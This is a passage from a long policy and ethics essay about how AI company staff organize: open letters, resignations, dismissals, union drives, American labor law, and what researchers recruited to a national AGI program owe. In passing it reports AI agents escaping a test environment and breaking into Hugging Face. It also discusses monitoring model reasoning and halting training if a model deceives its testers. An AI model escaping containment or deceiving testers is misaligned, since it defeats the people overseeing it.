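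The ACM rule on machine learning gives a member a definite professional reason to object to deploying a system whose risks nobody can predict, even if she takes no position on its purpose. But the rule concerns deployment, so someone who only trains or tests a model might think it does not apply to her. It also allows deployment with frequent reassessment, which a sponsor could offer without changing its plans.

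The IEEE code states the duty to disclose more plainly than the ACM code but doesn't specify to whom. An engineer on a classified program who told a newspaper about a danger might satisfy the code and commit a crime. She could report the danger to an inspector general or a legislative committee cleared to hear it, if one exists and she trusts it. The ACM code deals with the conflict a little better because its rule on confidentiality refers to the appropriate authorities, but on a state program the authority may be the sponsor.

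Expulsion from a professional society is a weak threat to someone whose employer doesn't care whether she belongs. It may matter more in open science, where researchers build their reputations through the journals and conferences these societies run. A similar dependence helped sustain the biologists' pause in 1974.

### Protecting members who object

A society may be able to protect people who raise safety concerns, even if it has little power to punish. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California, then building a highly automated railway, fired three engineers who had warned that its train controls were unsafe. Later that year a train ran off the end of the line. The engineers sued, and in 1975 the IEEE filed a supporting brief, arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect the public, so an employer may not fire her for carrying it out.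 The engineers settled before trial, so no court ruled on the argument, but an IEEE committee gave them an award in 1978.

The episode fits Goodin's principle that we should let others do their duty. The IEEE tried to protect those who spoke up from punishment, without asking its other members to leave the railway project. A society could go further by offering a legal fund, grants for people between jobs, or referees who will vouch for someone whose employer will not. Such help makes refusing less burdensome, and on Hindriks's account a duty becomes easier to establish as its burden falls. A weapons engineer who can count on a year's pay has less reason to wait until 50 others have signed.

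Secrecy also limits what a society can do. In the railway case, the engineers' concerns became public, and outside experts could check them. If three people on a classified program are dismissed for insubordination, a society may be unable to learn whether their warnings were sound. It could appoint members with security clearances to review such cases, but the government grants those clearances and can withdraw them.

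### What a member owes through her society

An ordinary member might press the society to act by voting, proposing a rule, or asking who sits on a task force and who pays them. Given the 2008 referendum, the member might also ask whether a new policy will be part of the enforceable code. An officer has larger duties because she sets agendas and appoints panels.

Suppose the 200 specialists belong to a society of 50,000 members, where a petition needs signatures from 1% of them, or 500, to force a ballot. Even if all 200 specialists signed, they would need 300 more signatures from members who work elsewhere. Those members risk much less by signing, so it is reasonable to ask them. But they also know much less about the program, and the specialists may not be free to explain it. A technical study by members with security clearances, like the 1987 study, could give the others a basis for judging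 the program before they vote.

The members may instead vote to declare the program acceptable. Unlike an association's vote to postpone a walkout, this doesn't require members to do anything, so a specialist on the losing side can still decline the work and raise the question again the following year.

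## How have AI researchers organized so far?

AI researchers need no license, and computing societies have little power over them, so most of their organizing has taken place inside the companies that employ them. They have written open letters, resigned in public, held sit-ins and tried to form a union. These efforts differ in what participants committed to do themselves. In a statement, signers give their views. In a request, they ask someone else, usually an employer or a government, to act. In a refusal, participants withhold their own work. In a lasting organization, the goal of Stephanie Collins's collectivization duty, members can meet again and make new decisions.

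### Letters before 2026

In 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and a few resigned over it. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. The program continued without Google, and by 2026 it was using a model made by Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*.

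The most successful letter by AI staff was about who should run their company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and 95% of the staff signed a demand that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They added that they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. That offer made the threat easy to make, and the number of signers made it believable. Altman was back within days. Four employees known for their concern about safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and Cullen O'Keefe, appear not to have signed, and none of them still worked at OpenAI by May 2024.

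In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so. Whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked the companies to lift the agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously (Stars and Stripes, 2024). More than two years later, OpenAI researchers were still asking the company to explain how they may talk to outside safety groups.

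### The Pentagon's terms

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept broader military uses of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. In late February, more than 200 employees of those two companies signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urging their leaders to hold to the same two limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

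The signers thought that the Pentagon was making each company fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). This is an assurance problem like that of the 60 doubting specialists, and the signers tried to solve it by publishing a list of names. The list grew to almost a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, even though the Pentagon had by then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

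Staff at each company learned from the letter about staff at the other, but it did not bind the executives who would sign the contracts, and the signers did not promise to stop work if their leaders ignored them. The Pentagon also needed only one willing supplier, so the companies' refusal would have had to include everyone capable of doing the work, like the biologists' pause of 1974. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Pentagon canceled its contract with Anthropic and eventually agreed on one with OpenAI that allows AI to attack targets autonomously. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. Two OpenAI researchers criticized the deal publicly. Even if all 93 signers had refused to work on the contract, OpenAI could probably have staffed it without them.

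Google's staff had little more success. More than 100 of those who worked on AI wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits, according to The Decoder. In April more than 560 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified military work, warning that harmful uses could occur without employees' knowledge. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that the signatories included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon the same month.

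### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a request to the United States government, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down by itself.

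The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the request, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the request's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

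The executives' support makes a government more likely to listen to the letter, but it also means the letter is little evidence of whether staff would defy their employers. At least a quarter of the signers stayed anonymous, according to an opinion article in Deseret News (2026). Some may have feared their managers despite the endorsements, while others may have wanted to avoid public attention.

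The letter's wording helped it attract signers. They asked for the ability to slow down later, took no position on slowing down now, and used the milder word "pacing," coined by Jasmine Wang, a program manager on OpenAI's safety team. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the result too soft. He said experts disagreed about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization was 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers with similar estimates for a bridge collapse would close the bridge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Soares in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also wanted stronger language, but he thought the organizers had found about the best available balance between how much a letter says and who will sign it. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto involved the same trade-off.

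Even so, many people signed without agreeing on what should happen next. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google said deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the letter mainly for establishing common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and he hoped they would start without waiting for the government.

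Common knowledge may not be enough. Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 3, racing each other at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If racing ahead of a rival that has slowed is also worth 2, they are in the Stag Hunt, and each will slow down once it is confident enough that the other will. But if it is worth 4, because the racing company captures the market, each does better by racing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as the Axios headline called it, and confidence in the other company does not solve it. The companies then need someone to check on both and penalize cheating. A government could do this, which may be why the signers went to Washington instead of just asking their employers to cooperate.

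Eventually 1,386 people signed, though it is hard to say what share of the workforce that was. Andrew Trask compared the early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz quotes his results.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Wang later guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading laboratories. That implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000 employees, but Trask counted more than 26,000 people at three companies, so Wang was probably using a narrower definition of staff. Even 10% is far below the 51 in 200 needed to delay the example program, and not everyone who signs a request would sign a refusal. But many of the signers held senior posts, and a few people with scarce skills can matter out of proportion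 to their number.

### One resignation and a new coalition

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September and said that incidents like this had added to his fear that companies were losing control of what they built. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and, according to Fortune (2026), described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

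Coxon's colleagues reacted immediately to his resignation. "Jacob took the group chat public," an Anthropic employee wrote in a message quoted in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Researchers at OpenAI, Google and Meta also discussed his posts in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw more than a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, and staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own warnings. Some employees urged their executives to pause development.

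That Saturday Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Altman quickly agreed and promised to give independent evaluators lasting access to OpenAI's work, much like an employee's. Coxon's resignation was not the only cause. The executives had endorsed Pacing the Frontier in July, and the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed people inside the companies. Coxon probably helped by showing that many employees privately shared the same view, which made it easier for others to state it.

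The companies also had reasons not to act. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and executives worried that an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law or let Chinese companies catch up. Employees talked to each other often but had no way to make decisions together. According to The Irish Times, some joked that they could no longer keep track of all their open letters and group chats.

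The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is an attempt to change that. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. Its organizers want to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments," and Mishkin encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. By November it was supporting employees who wanted to organize and looking into different forms of organization. The published descriptions mention no vote or membership rules, so in Collins's terms it may still be closer to a coalition than a collective.

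### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning and catch it misbehaving.

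OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information and broke clear policies. After the three published a letter on 8 October defending themselves, the company's research leaders replied that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter." In the same statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, saying that employment matters are usually private.

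The researchers said OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak said the company told him in person, and never in writing, that it objected to how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Both believe the real reason was their work on safety.

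OpenAI's complaint about Wang concerned an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company had given her access to it for recruiting and the IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked. They said she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. They also denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had described a new and less monitorable model design.

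Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has kept its evidence private and the researchers can describe only the reasons they heard. Even if OpenAI is right, its staff learned that an employee can lose her job over outside contacts without anyone publicly explaining which contacts were wrong. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups. They wrote that internal policies on the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time," which would make the limits hard to know.

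They also warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang told current employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next." Mishkin, too, predicted a chilling effect. All these warnings come from people who have left the company. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented. Fear would explain their silence, but so would agreement with the decision or a wish to stay out of a personnel dispute.

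OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which also included keeping models monitorable and honoring its promise to place outside auditors inside the company. It said it was finalizing contracts with assessors. Despite this agreement in principle, the three researchers did not get their jobs back. Their dismissals also set back organizers, because the three had been unusually active in work across companies. Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on monitorability, written with people from across the industry. Anyone trying to build a body that spans several companies has to talk to outsiders regularly, so a vague rule about outside contacts makes that person easier to dismiss.

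### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Other AI staff have objected more to AI's current military uses than to a future loss of control over it. Sofia Liguori, an Italian researcher in London, spent three years at Google DeepMind using AI to route electricity more efficiently. According to the newsletter HR News, she learned about Project Nimbus when Google fired American employees who had protested it in 2024. Nimbus is a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government.

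On 16 April 2024, workers held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale. Google fired about 28 people that week and more over the following days, about 50 in total according to the protesters' group, No Tech for Apartheid. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken a direct part in disrupting its buildings, but some of the fired workers said many of those dismissed had never entered the offices.

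A colleague who was leaving DeepMind for ethical reasons later put Liguori in touch with people trying to form a union there. Liguori stayed another year to organize. In February 2026 she helped lead a demonstration outside the London office, and the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract in April, she stopped working and used her sick leave and vacation days. She resigned in October with a letter to colleagues titled "Stay Human," and told the news program Democracy Now! that her company was "complicit in a genocide." Israel strongly rejects the charge of genocide, and Google denies that its technology harms civilians.

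Liguori regretted that she and her colleagues had only petitioned. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said. She may have overestimated how many would have joined. She had told The Intercept that colleagues broadly agreed about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but disagreed about military work in general, and that many accepted the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. A strike over only autonomous weapons and mass surveillance might have attracted more people, but Google could then have ended it by promising to respect limits on both while keeping the Pentagon contract.

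### What participants committed themselves to

| Effort | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Project Maven, 2018 | Request; a few resignations | Google left, and the program continued |
| OpenAI staff on Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Request, backed by a threat to leave | The board reinstated him |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Request | Staff were still asking for clear rules in 2026 |
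| Sit-ins over Nimbus, 2024 | Protest, close to a refusal | Google fired at least 28 people |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Request | OpenAI and Google made deals with the Pentagon |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Request | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | One person's refusal, with a statement | Colleagues at several companies spoke out |
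| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, September 2026 | Lasting organization, still forming | It began supporting employees who want to organize |
| DeepMind union drive | Lasting organization, still forming | No strike by the time Liguori left |

Most of these efforts were requests, which people found easiest to join. They have worked best when the employer already agreed or, as in 2023, had reason to fear losing nearly all its staff. The protesters who came closest to a joint refusal lost their jobs. None of these efforts used a conditional pledge.

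### Leaving or staying to organize

Coxon and Liguori both left, but others who share their worries argue that concerned staff should stay. A researcher who stays keeps her access to colleagues and information, and the company still has something to lose if she objects. If she leaves, she stops contributing to work she thinks harmful and can speak more freely, though in 2024 Kokotajlo had to give up equity in OpenAI to be able to criticize it.

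Resignations have had uneven effects. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products." The team had studied how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI shut it down that week and moved its work into other groups. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had left in recent months. Coxon's departure drew a much larger response, partly because it followed the Hugging Face incident and because many of his colleagues were already talking to one another. People who resign before their colleagues share their doubts can expect a smaller response.

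Departures also make it harder for those who remain to act together. Suppose that 60 of the 200 specialists in the earlier example would join a refusal that needs 51 to succeed. If ten of the 60 resign one at a time and the sponsor replaces them with enthusiasts, only 50 are left, and nobody may notice that a refusal can no longer succeed. If the ten resigned together, they might prompt others to join them.

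This argument for staying is strong only if somebody is organizing. A researcher who stays and does nothing but her job contributes as much to the program as an enthusiast would. She may also find it easier each year to believe that her influence justifies her work. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as her company dropping its promised outside audits, and telling colleagues she trusts.

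Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued for staying in a November 2026 post. He argued that employers in many other fields can easily replace workers who organize, but that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to leave. The organization would not have to be a recognized union. It could press a company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, or to disclose how much computing power it gives to safety. Executives who mean their promises might welcome such an organization, because outsiders would have more reason to believe a promise that employees could enforce.

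Alexander's most ambitious suggestion concerns the race between companies. If OpenAI's leaders ordered staff to build a model that is harder to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise build one first, an employee group at OpenAI could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether its members would strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If both groups agreed to refuse, neither company would have to fear that the other would build it first. This conditional pledge between organizations would address the problem that made the letter of February 2026 fail. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model, but he thinks the agreement could give governments a starting point for a wider one.

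The leverage Alexander describes is plausible but hard to measure. OpenAI's staff had it in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave. But the company also dismissed three prominent safety researchers at once, and it may be much less afraid of losing safety researchers than the people who train its models. Organizers would therefore need to recruit beyond the safety teams, just as the opponents of Star Wars needed engineers as well as physicists. Alexander suggests organizing first around the automation of AI research, since it threatens the jobs even of researchers who are not worried about the other dangers.

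Organizers also told him that people who would rather leave should first talk to Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice. A researcher may be able to win concessions by threatening to quit, and if she does leave, she can plan how to get attention, as Coxon did. Alexander warns that people who complain internally and then leak a document are easy to identify. That is a problem for anyone who takes seriously Hindriks's duty, which requires her to approach her colleagues first.

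### What American law protects

Alexander relies partly on the National Labor Relations Act, which governs relations between private employers and their workers in the United States. Section 7 protects employees who engage in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection," including, as HR News explains, workers without a union. The statute's text therefore supports his claim that researchers could gain protection by acting together without first winning a union election.

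Whether the law protects them depends on the issue they are acting on. The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that political advocacy can be protected if it relates to employees' interests as employees. That case was about workers handing out a newsletter at their plant, so it does not show that the law would protect a strike over national policy. Alexander similarly thinks that whistleblower protections, audit requirements and the staffing of safety teams could count as workplace issues, but doubts that a strike against dangerous AI in general would. He says that even the argument that human extinction would worsen working conditions probably fails, because the harm must affect the workplace more than everything else.

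Companies may lawfully fire workers who strike without this protection, though Alexander expects them to hesitate because skilled researchers are scarce and the publicity would be terrible. Those who strike over working conditions have more protection, but their employer can hire permanent replacements. Under long-standing Supreme Court decisions, replaced strikers remain employees, and the company must generally offer them suitable jobs as these open up. Alexander therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the company can fire them because their jobs are filled.

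The Act also has limits that matter in AI companies. It excludes supervisors, so a senior researcher who hires and directs a team may have no protection, even though her signature would have the most influence. It would not have helped Liguori in London. Belonging to an employee group also doesn't allow a researcher to break a genuine confidentiality rule. If the three OpenAI researchers had belonged to one, they could have argued that the company's stated reason for dismissing them was a pretext, but they would still have had to show that the real reason was protected activity.

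Alexander admits that a strike agreement between the staffs of two companies might be on the edge of legality, especially if their executives had quietly encouraged it. A recognized majority union would have stronger bargaining rights and more freedom from antitrust law, but it would also face closer scrutiny if it strayed from workplace matters. He expects employees at AI companies to organize informally for that reason, and thinks a court case over a borderline strike might last until it no longer mattered.

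The legal process can be slow. The workers whom Google fired over Nimbus complained to the labor board at the end of April 2024, and by late October 2026 HR News had found no public report of an outcome. Alexander thinks that AI could start making its own researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. In the example of the 200 specialists, AI systems able to do the work of 30 of them would raise the number of refusals needed from 51 to 81, just as 30 human replacements would.

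## What would the duty ask of a researcher recruited to a national AGI program?

A national AGI program is an effort, led or directed by a government, to build artificial general intelligence ahead of rival states. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that the United States runs one. It has a task force on AI, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, a large science program and classified military contracts, and a national program could develop from any of them.

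### What the United States has so far

In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump uses the phrase as a new name for AI in general. The executive order that introduced the new name keeps the definition of AI already in federal law, according to *The Task Force Is Real* (2026) in the newsletter The White Rabbit Report.

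The force first met officially on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report to Trump. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders will commission a study of AI's risks and set up a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. They discussed no new laws or rules. The final report must also cover civil liberties and the possible effects of overregulation, according to Hindustan Times. Building AI models is not among the force's published tasks.

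The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models. By the end of January they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and a board committee is to review compliance. Apart from Trump, all the signatories are companies, so if a government agency started building AGI, the accord would not commit it to hiring an auditor.

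The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is closer in size to a national program. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) calls it a national initiative to build the world's most powerful scientific platform, and its supporters have compared it to the Manhattan Project. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, model access and other help. Contributors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*.

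But Genesis mostly uses AI to do other science. In its first year it supported 297 projects, ranging from fusion to biology, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Its director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that he and the heads of two national laboratories declined to define success by any single achievement, whereas a national AGI program would be judged by one, building AGI.

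The military contracts are harder to assess because much about them is secret. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). In July 2025 four AI companies signed contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic after the dispute over limits on military use. These contracts buy the use of models that companies build for their own reasons, and the public record does not show the Pentagon directing anyone to build AGI.

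So none of the four is a national AGI program. Private companies are trying to build AGI with their investors' money, and the government wants them to stay ahead. Some people want the state to take over, including Ackerman (2026), who argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that such a dangerous technology cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. A national program could therefore begin as an attempt to make AI safer. It might also begin unannounced, if the government classified part of a company's research or attached enough conditions to its contracts. A researcher at that company could then become part of a national program without changing jobs.

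### What is known of China

China's government directs its AI industry more closely, but AGI seems to be only one of its goals. Business Standard's *Beyond AI* reports that the government's plans for 2026 to 2030 include exploring paths toward AGI, alongside quantum technology, fusion, biomanufacturing and brain-computer interfaces. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says that Chinese officials care most about spreading AI through the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

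The Chinese state has plenty of money for either practical AI applications or AGI. According to a Greek summary of a New York Times report, economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The summary also describes the leadership as putting practical applications ahead of AGI. But President Xi Jinping has praised China's ability to pick a strategic goal and concentrate resources on it, so priorities could change quickly, and outsiders might not learn of a secret program for years.

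### Who gave scientists the right to decide?

If a national AGI program began and the 200 specialists on it considered a joint refusal, one objection would be that the decision does not belong to them. Voters choose the people who decide about national security and can remove them at the next election. Nobody elected the specialists, and their power to stop the program comes from their scarce skills, which don't make them right. If they may use that power, so may weapons engineers who think a peace treaty is a mistake. The government must also consider intelligence and promises to allies that a specialist in one laboratory never sees.

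Officials already make this argument about companies. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, concluded from the dispute with Anthropic that the military's rules and policies cannot be in a company's hands. OpenAI partly agrees. It said in a statement that the role of companies like itself was "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

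The specialists can answer that winning an election entitles a government to pay for a program, but not to any particular person's work. This fully answers the objection when one person declines a job, because the government can still offer more money, hire somebody else or change the project. It is less convincing when 51 people refuse together because they know the government cannot replace them, since for a while they decide what happens. They seem to owe the public more than a single refuser does, including an explanation and terms the government could meet.

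Recruited researchers can also ask what voters have approved. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, although a Senate committee has proposed about $468 million for Genesis-related work. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Super Intelligence Force has no congressionally authorized strategy. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari calls for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a column that opposes stalling development, cites a September poll in which a majority, including Trump's voters, favored an immediate halt to superintelligence.

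This shows that elected officials disagree, and that people who say no to AGI are not obviously defying the public. It does not mean that researchers should make the decision. People who tell a pollster that they want a halt may care more about taxes when they vote. A specialist who relied on polls would also have to change her mind whenever public opinion changed.

The specialists have a better answer if the program is classified, because voters can't judge it and most legislators may know little about it. The specialists could refuse to continue until the responsible committees of Congress have seen the evidence of danger and held a vote. That would use their scarce skills to put the choice before people who do have a mandate. If Congress decided to go ahead, a specialist could still decline to take part, but the case for organizing others to stop the program would be much weaker.

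The duty would not disappear, because an American election gives the government no authority to speak for people in Kenya or Brazil, who could also die if AI escaped human control. Nobody elected the specialists to speak for those people either. But the objection assumed that the government represents the people affected by the decision, and the government represents only about one in twenty-four of the people this danger threatens.

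The objection is strongest against secret resistance. A specialist who falsifies test results or quietly weakens a model prevents the government from making an informed choice, while one who openly refuses to work does not. The objection also has force against people who resist only because they think the program is a waste of money, since voters are entitled to spend money unwisely.

### Would refusing hand the lead to a rival?

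The other main objection is that organizing would slow the American program but not China's. American researchers can write open letters, meet lawyers and found associations, and Chinese researchers can do much less of this. If the duty to organize works at all, it will therefore work mostly in countries where people are free to organize. The Chinese government would build AGI anyway, and the world would face the same danger under a less accountable government.

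The available evidence about China's position partly supports the objection. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), the people who build and regulate leading Chinese models do not intend to slow down while America improves its own. Some engineers regard the end of humanity as a problem for countries that are further ahead. But China's internet regulator warned in 2025 that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, and in July Xi said that AI should always be under human control.

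An example with invented numbers shows how the argument depends on its assumptions. Suppose that an AGI program carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if the United States finishes first and 30% if China does. If nobody refuses, the United States has an 80% chance of finishing first, and the overall risk is 22%. If American specialists refuse, that chance falls to 40% and the overall risk rises to 26%.

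The calculation assumes that slowing one country makes neither program safer. But a slower American program might use the extra time for testing, and a rival under less pressure might do the same. If the refusal cut the risk of both programs by a quarter, the overall risk would be 19.5%, less than if nobody had refused. With these numbers, the refusal lowers the overall risk if it cuts the risk of both programs by more than about 15%. Nobody knows the real values, and people who disagree about whether to refuse are often disagreeing about them.

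The size of the lead also matters. Chinese researchers told Mint that they trail American laboratories by months or more. If they are right, Americans could pause for a shorter time than that without losing first place, provided their rivals did not speed up in response. A permanent refusal would probably give up the lead.

Another problem with the objection is that Chinese researchers could also say that if they stopped, the Americans would get there first. If the argument always justified continuing, no researcher anywhere could have reason to refuse, however dangerous the technology was. By Goodin's condition on excuses, someone who works on the program because of China should be willing to support a slowdown that China joined.

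The rival-state objection is thus a strong reason not to demand that one country stop unconditionally, but a weak reason not to demand preparations for a slowdown in both countries. Contacts like those at Pugwash could help researchers learn what their counterparts would accept, although a security clearance would make such contacts much harder to maintain.

### Asking for less than a stop

Both objections become weaker when the specialists ask for something less than the end of the program. They could set at least four kinds of terms:

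- **Safety conditions.** The program would agree in advance on results that would halt training, such as a model deceiving its testers, and on who could order the halt. OpenAI has told California's governor that it supports requiring "effective shutdown controls." Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has called technical kill switches redundant, so specialists would need to specify what a shutdown control must be able to do.
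- **Outside inspection.** People with security clearances, but from outside the program's chain of command, would test its models and report to Congress. The companies have already promised to hire outside auditors, so the specialists would be asking the government to accept what it asked of them.
- **A mutual slowdown.** The program would continue while the government developed ways to check that rivals were keeping an agreement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a strategy from the research institute RAND that aims to secure an American advantage and still recommends building technology to verify agreements.
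- **A different purpose.** The sponsor would spend more of its computing power on uses such as medicine and less on making AI that improves itself. Townhall's column proposes that companies devote at least 75% of their computing power to serving customers and researchers, and that outside evaluators check this.

RAND's advice is useful to organizers because it comes from people who want America to win. A colleague who would never sign a letter against the program might sign one asking for better verification. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, has urged Americans in any talks with China to pay attention to what information they can expect in return for what they share. Her caution is a good argument for verification methods that reveal little beyond what they are meant to verify.

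Safety conditions are also easier to enforce by refusing to work than a general demand to stop is. If 51 specialists threaten to leave unless inspectors can enter by June, the sponsor can keep them by admitting the inspectors. If they threaten to leave unless the program closes, the sponsor has no reason to bargain and a strong reason to look for replacements. But a sponsor can accept conditions on paper and then weaken them. The specialists need a way to find out whether that has happened, which makes outside inspection the most important of the four conditions.

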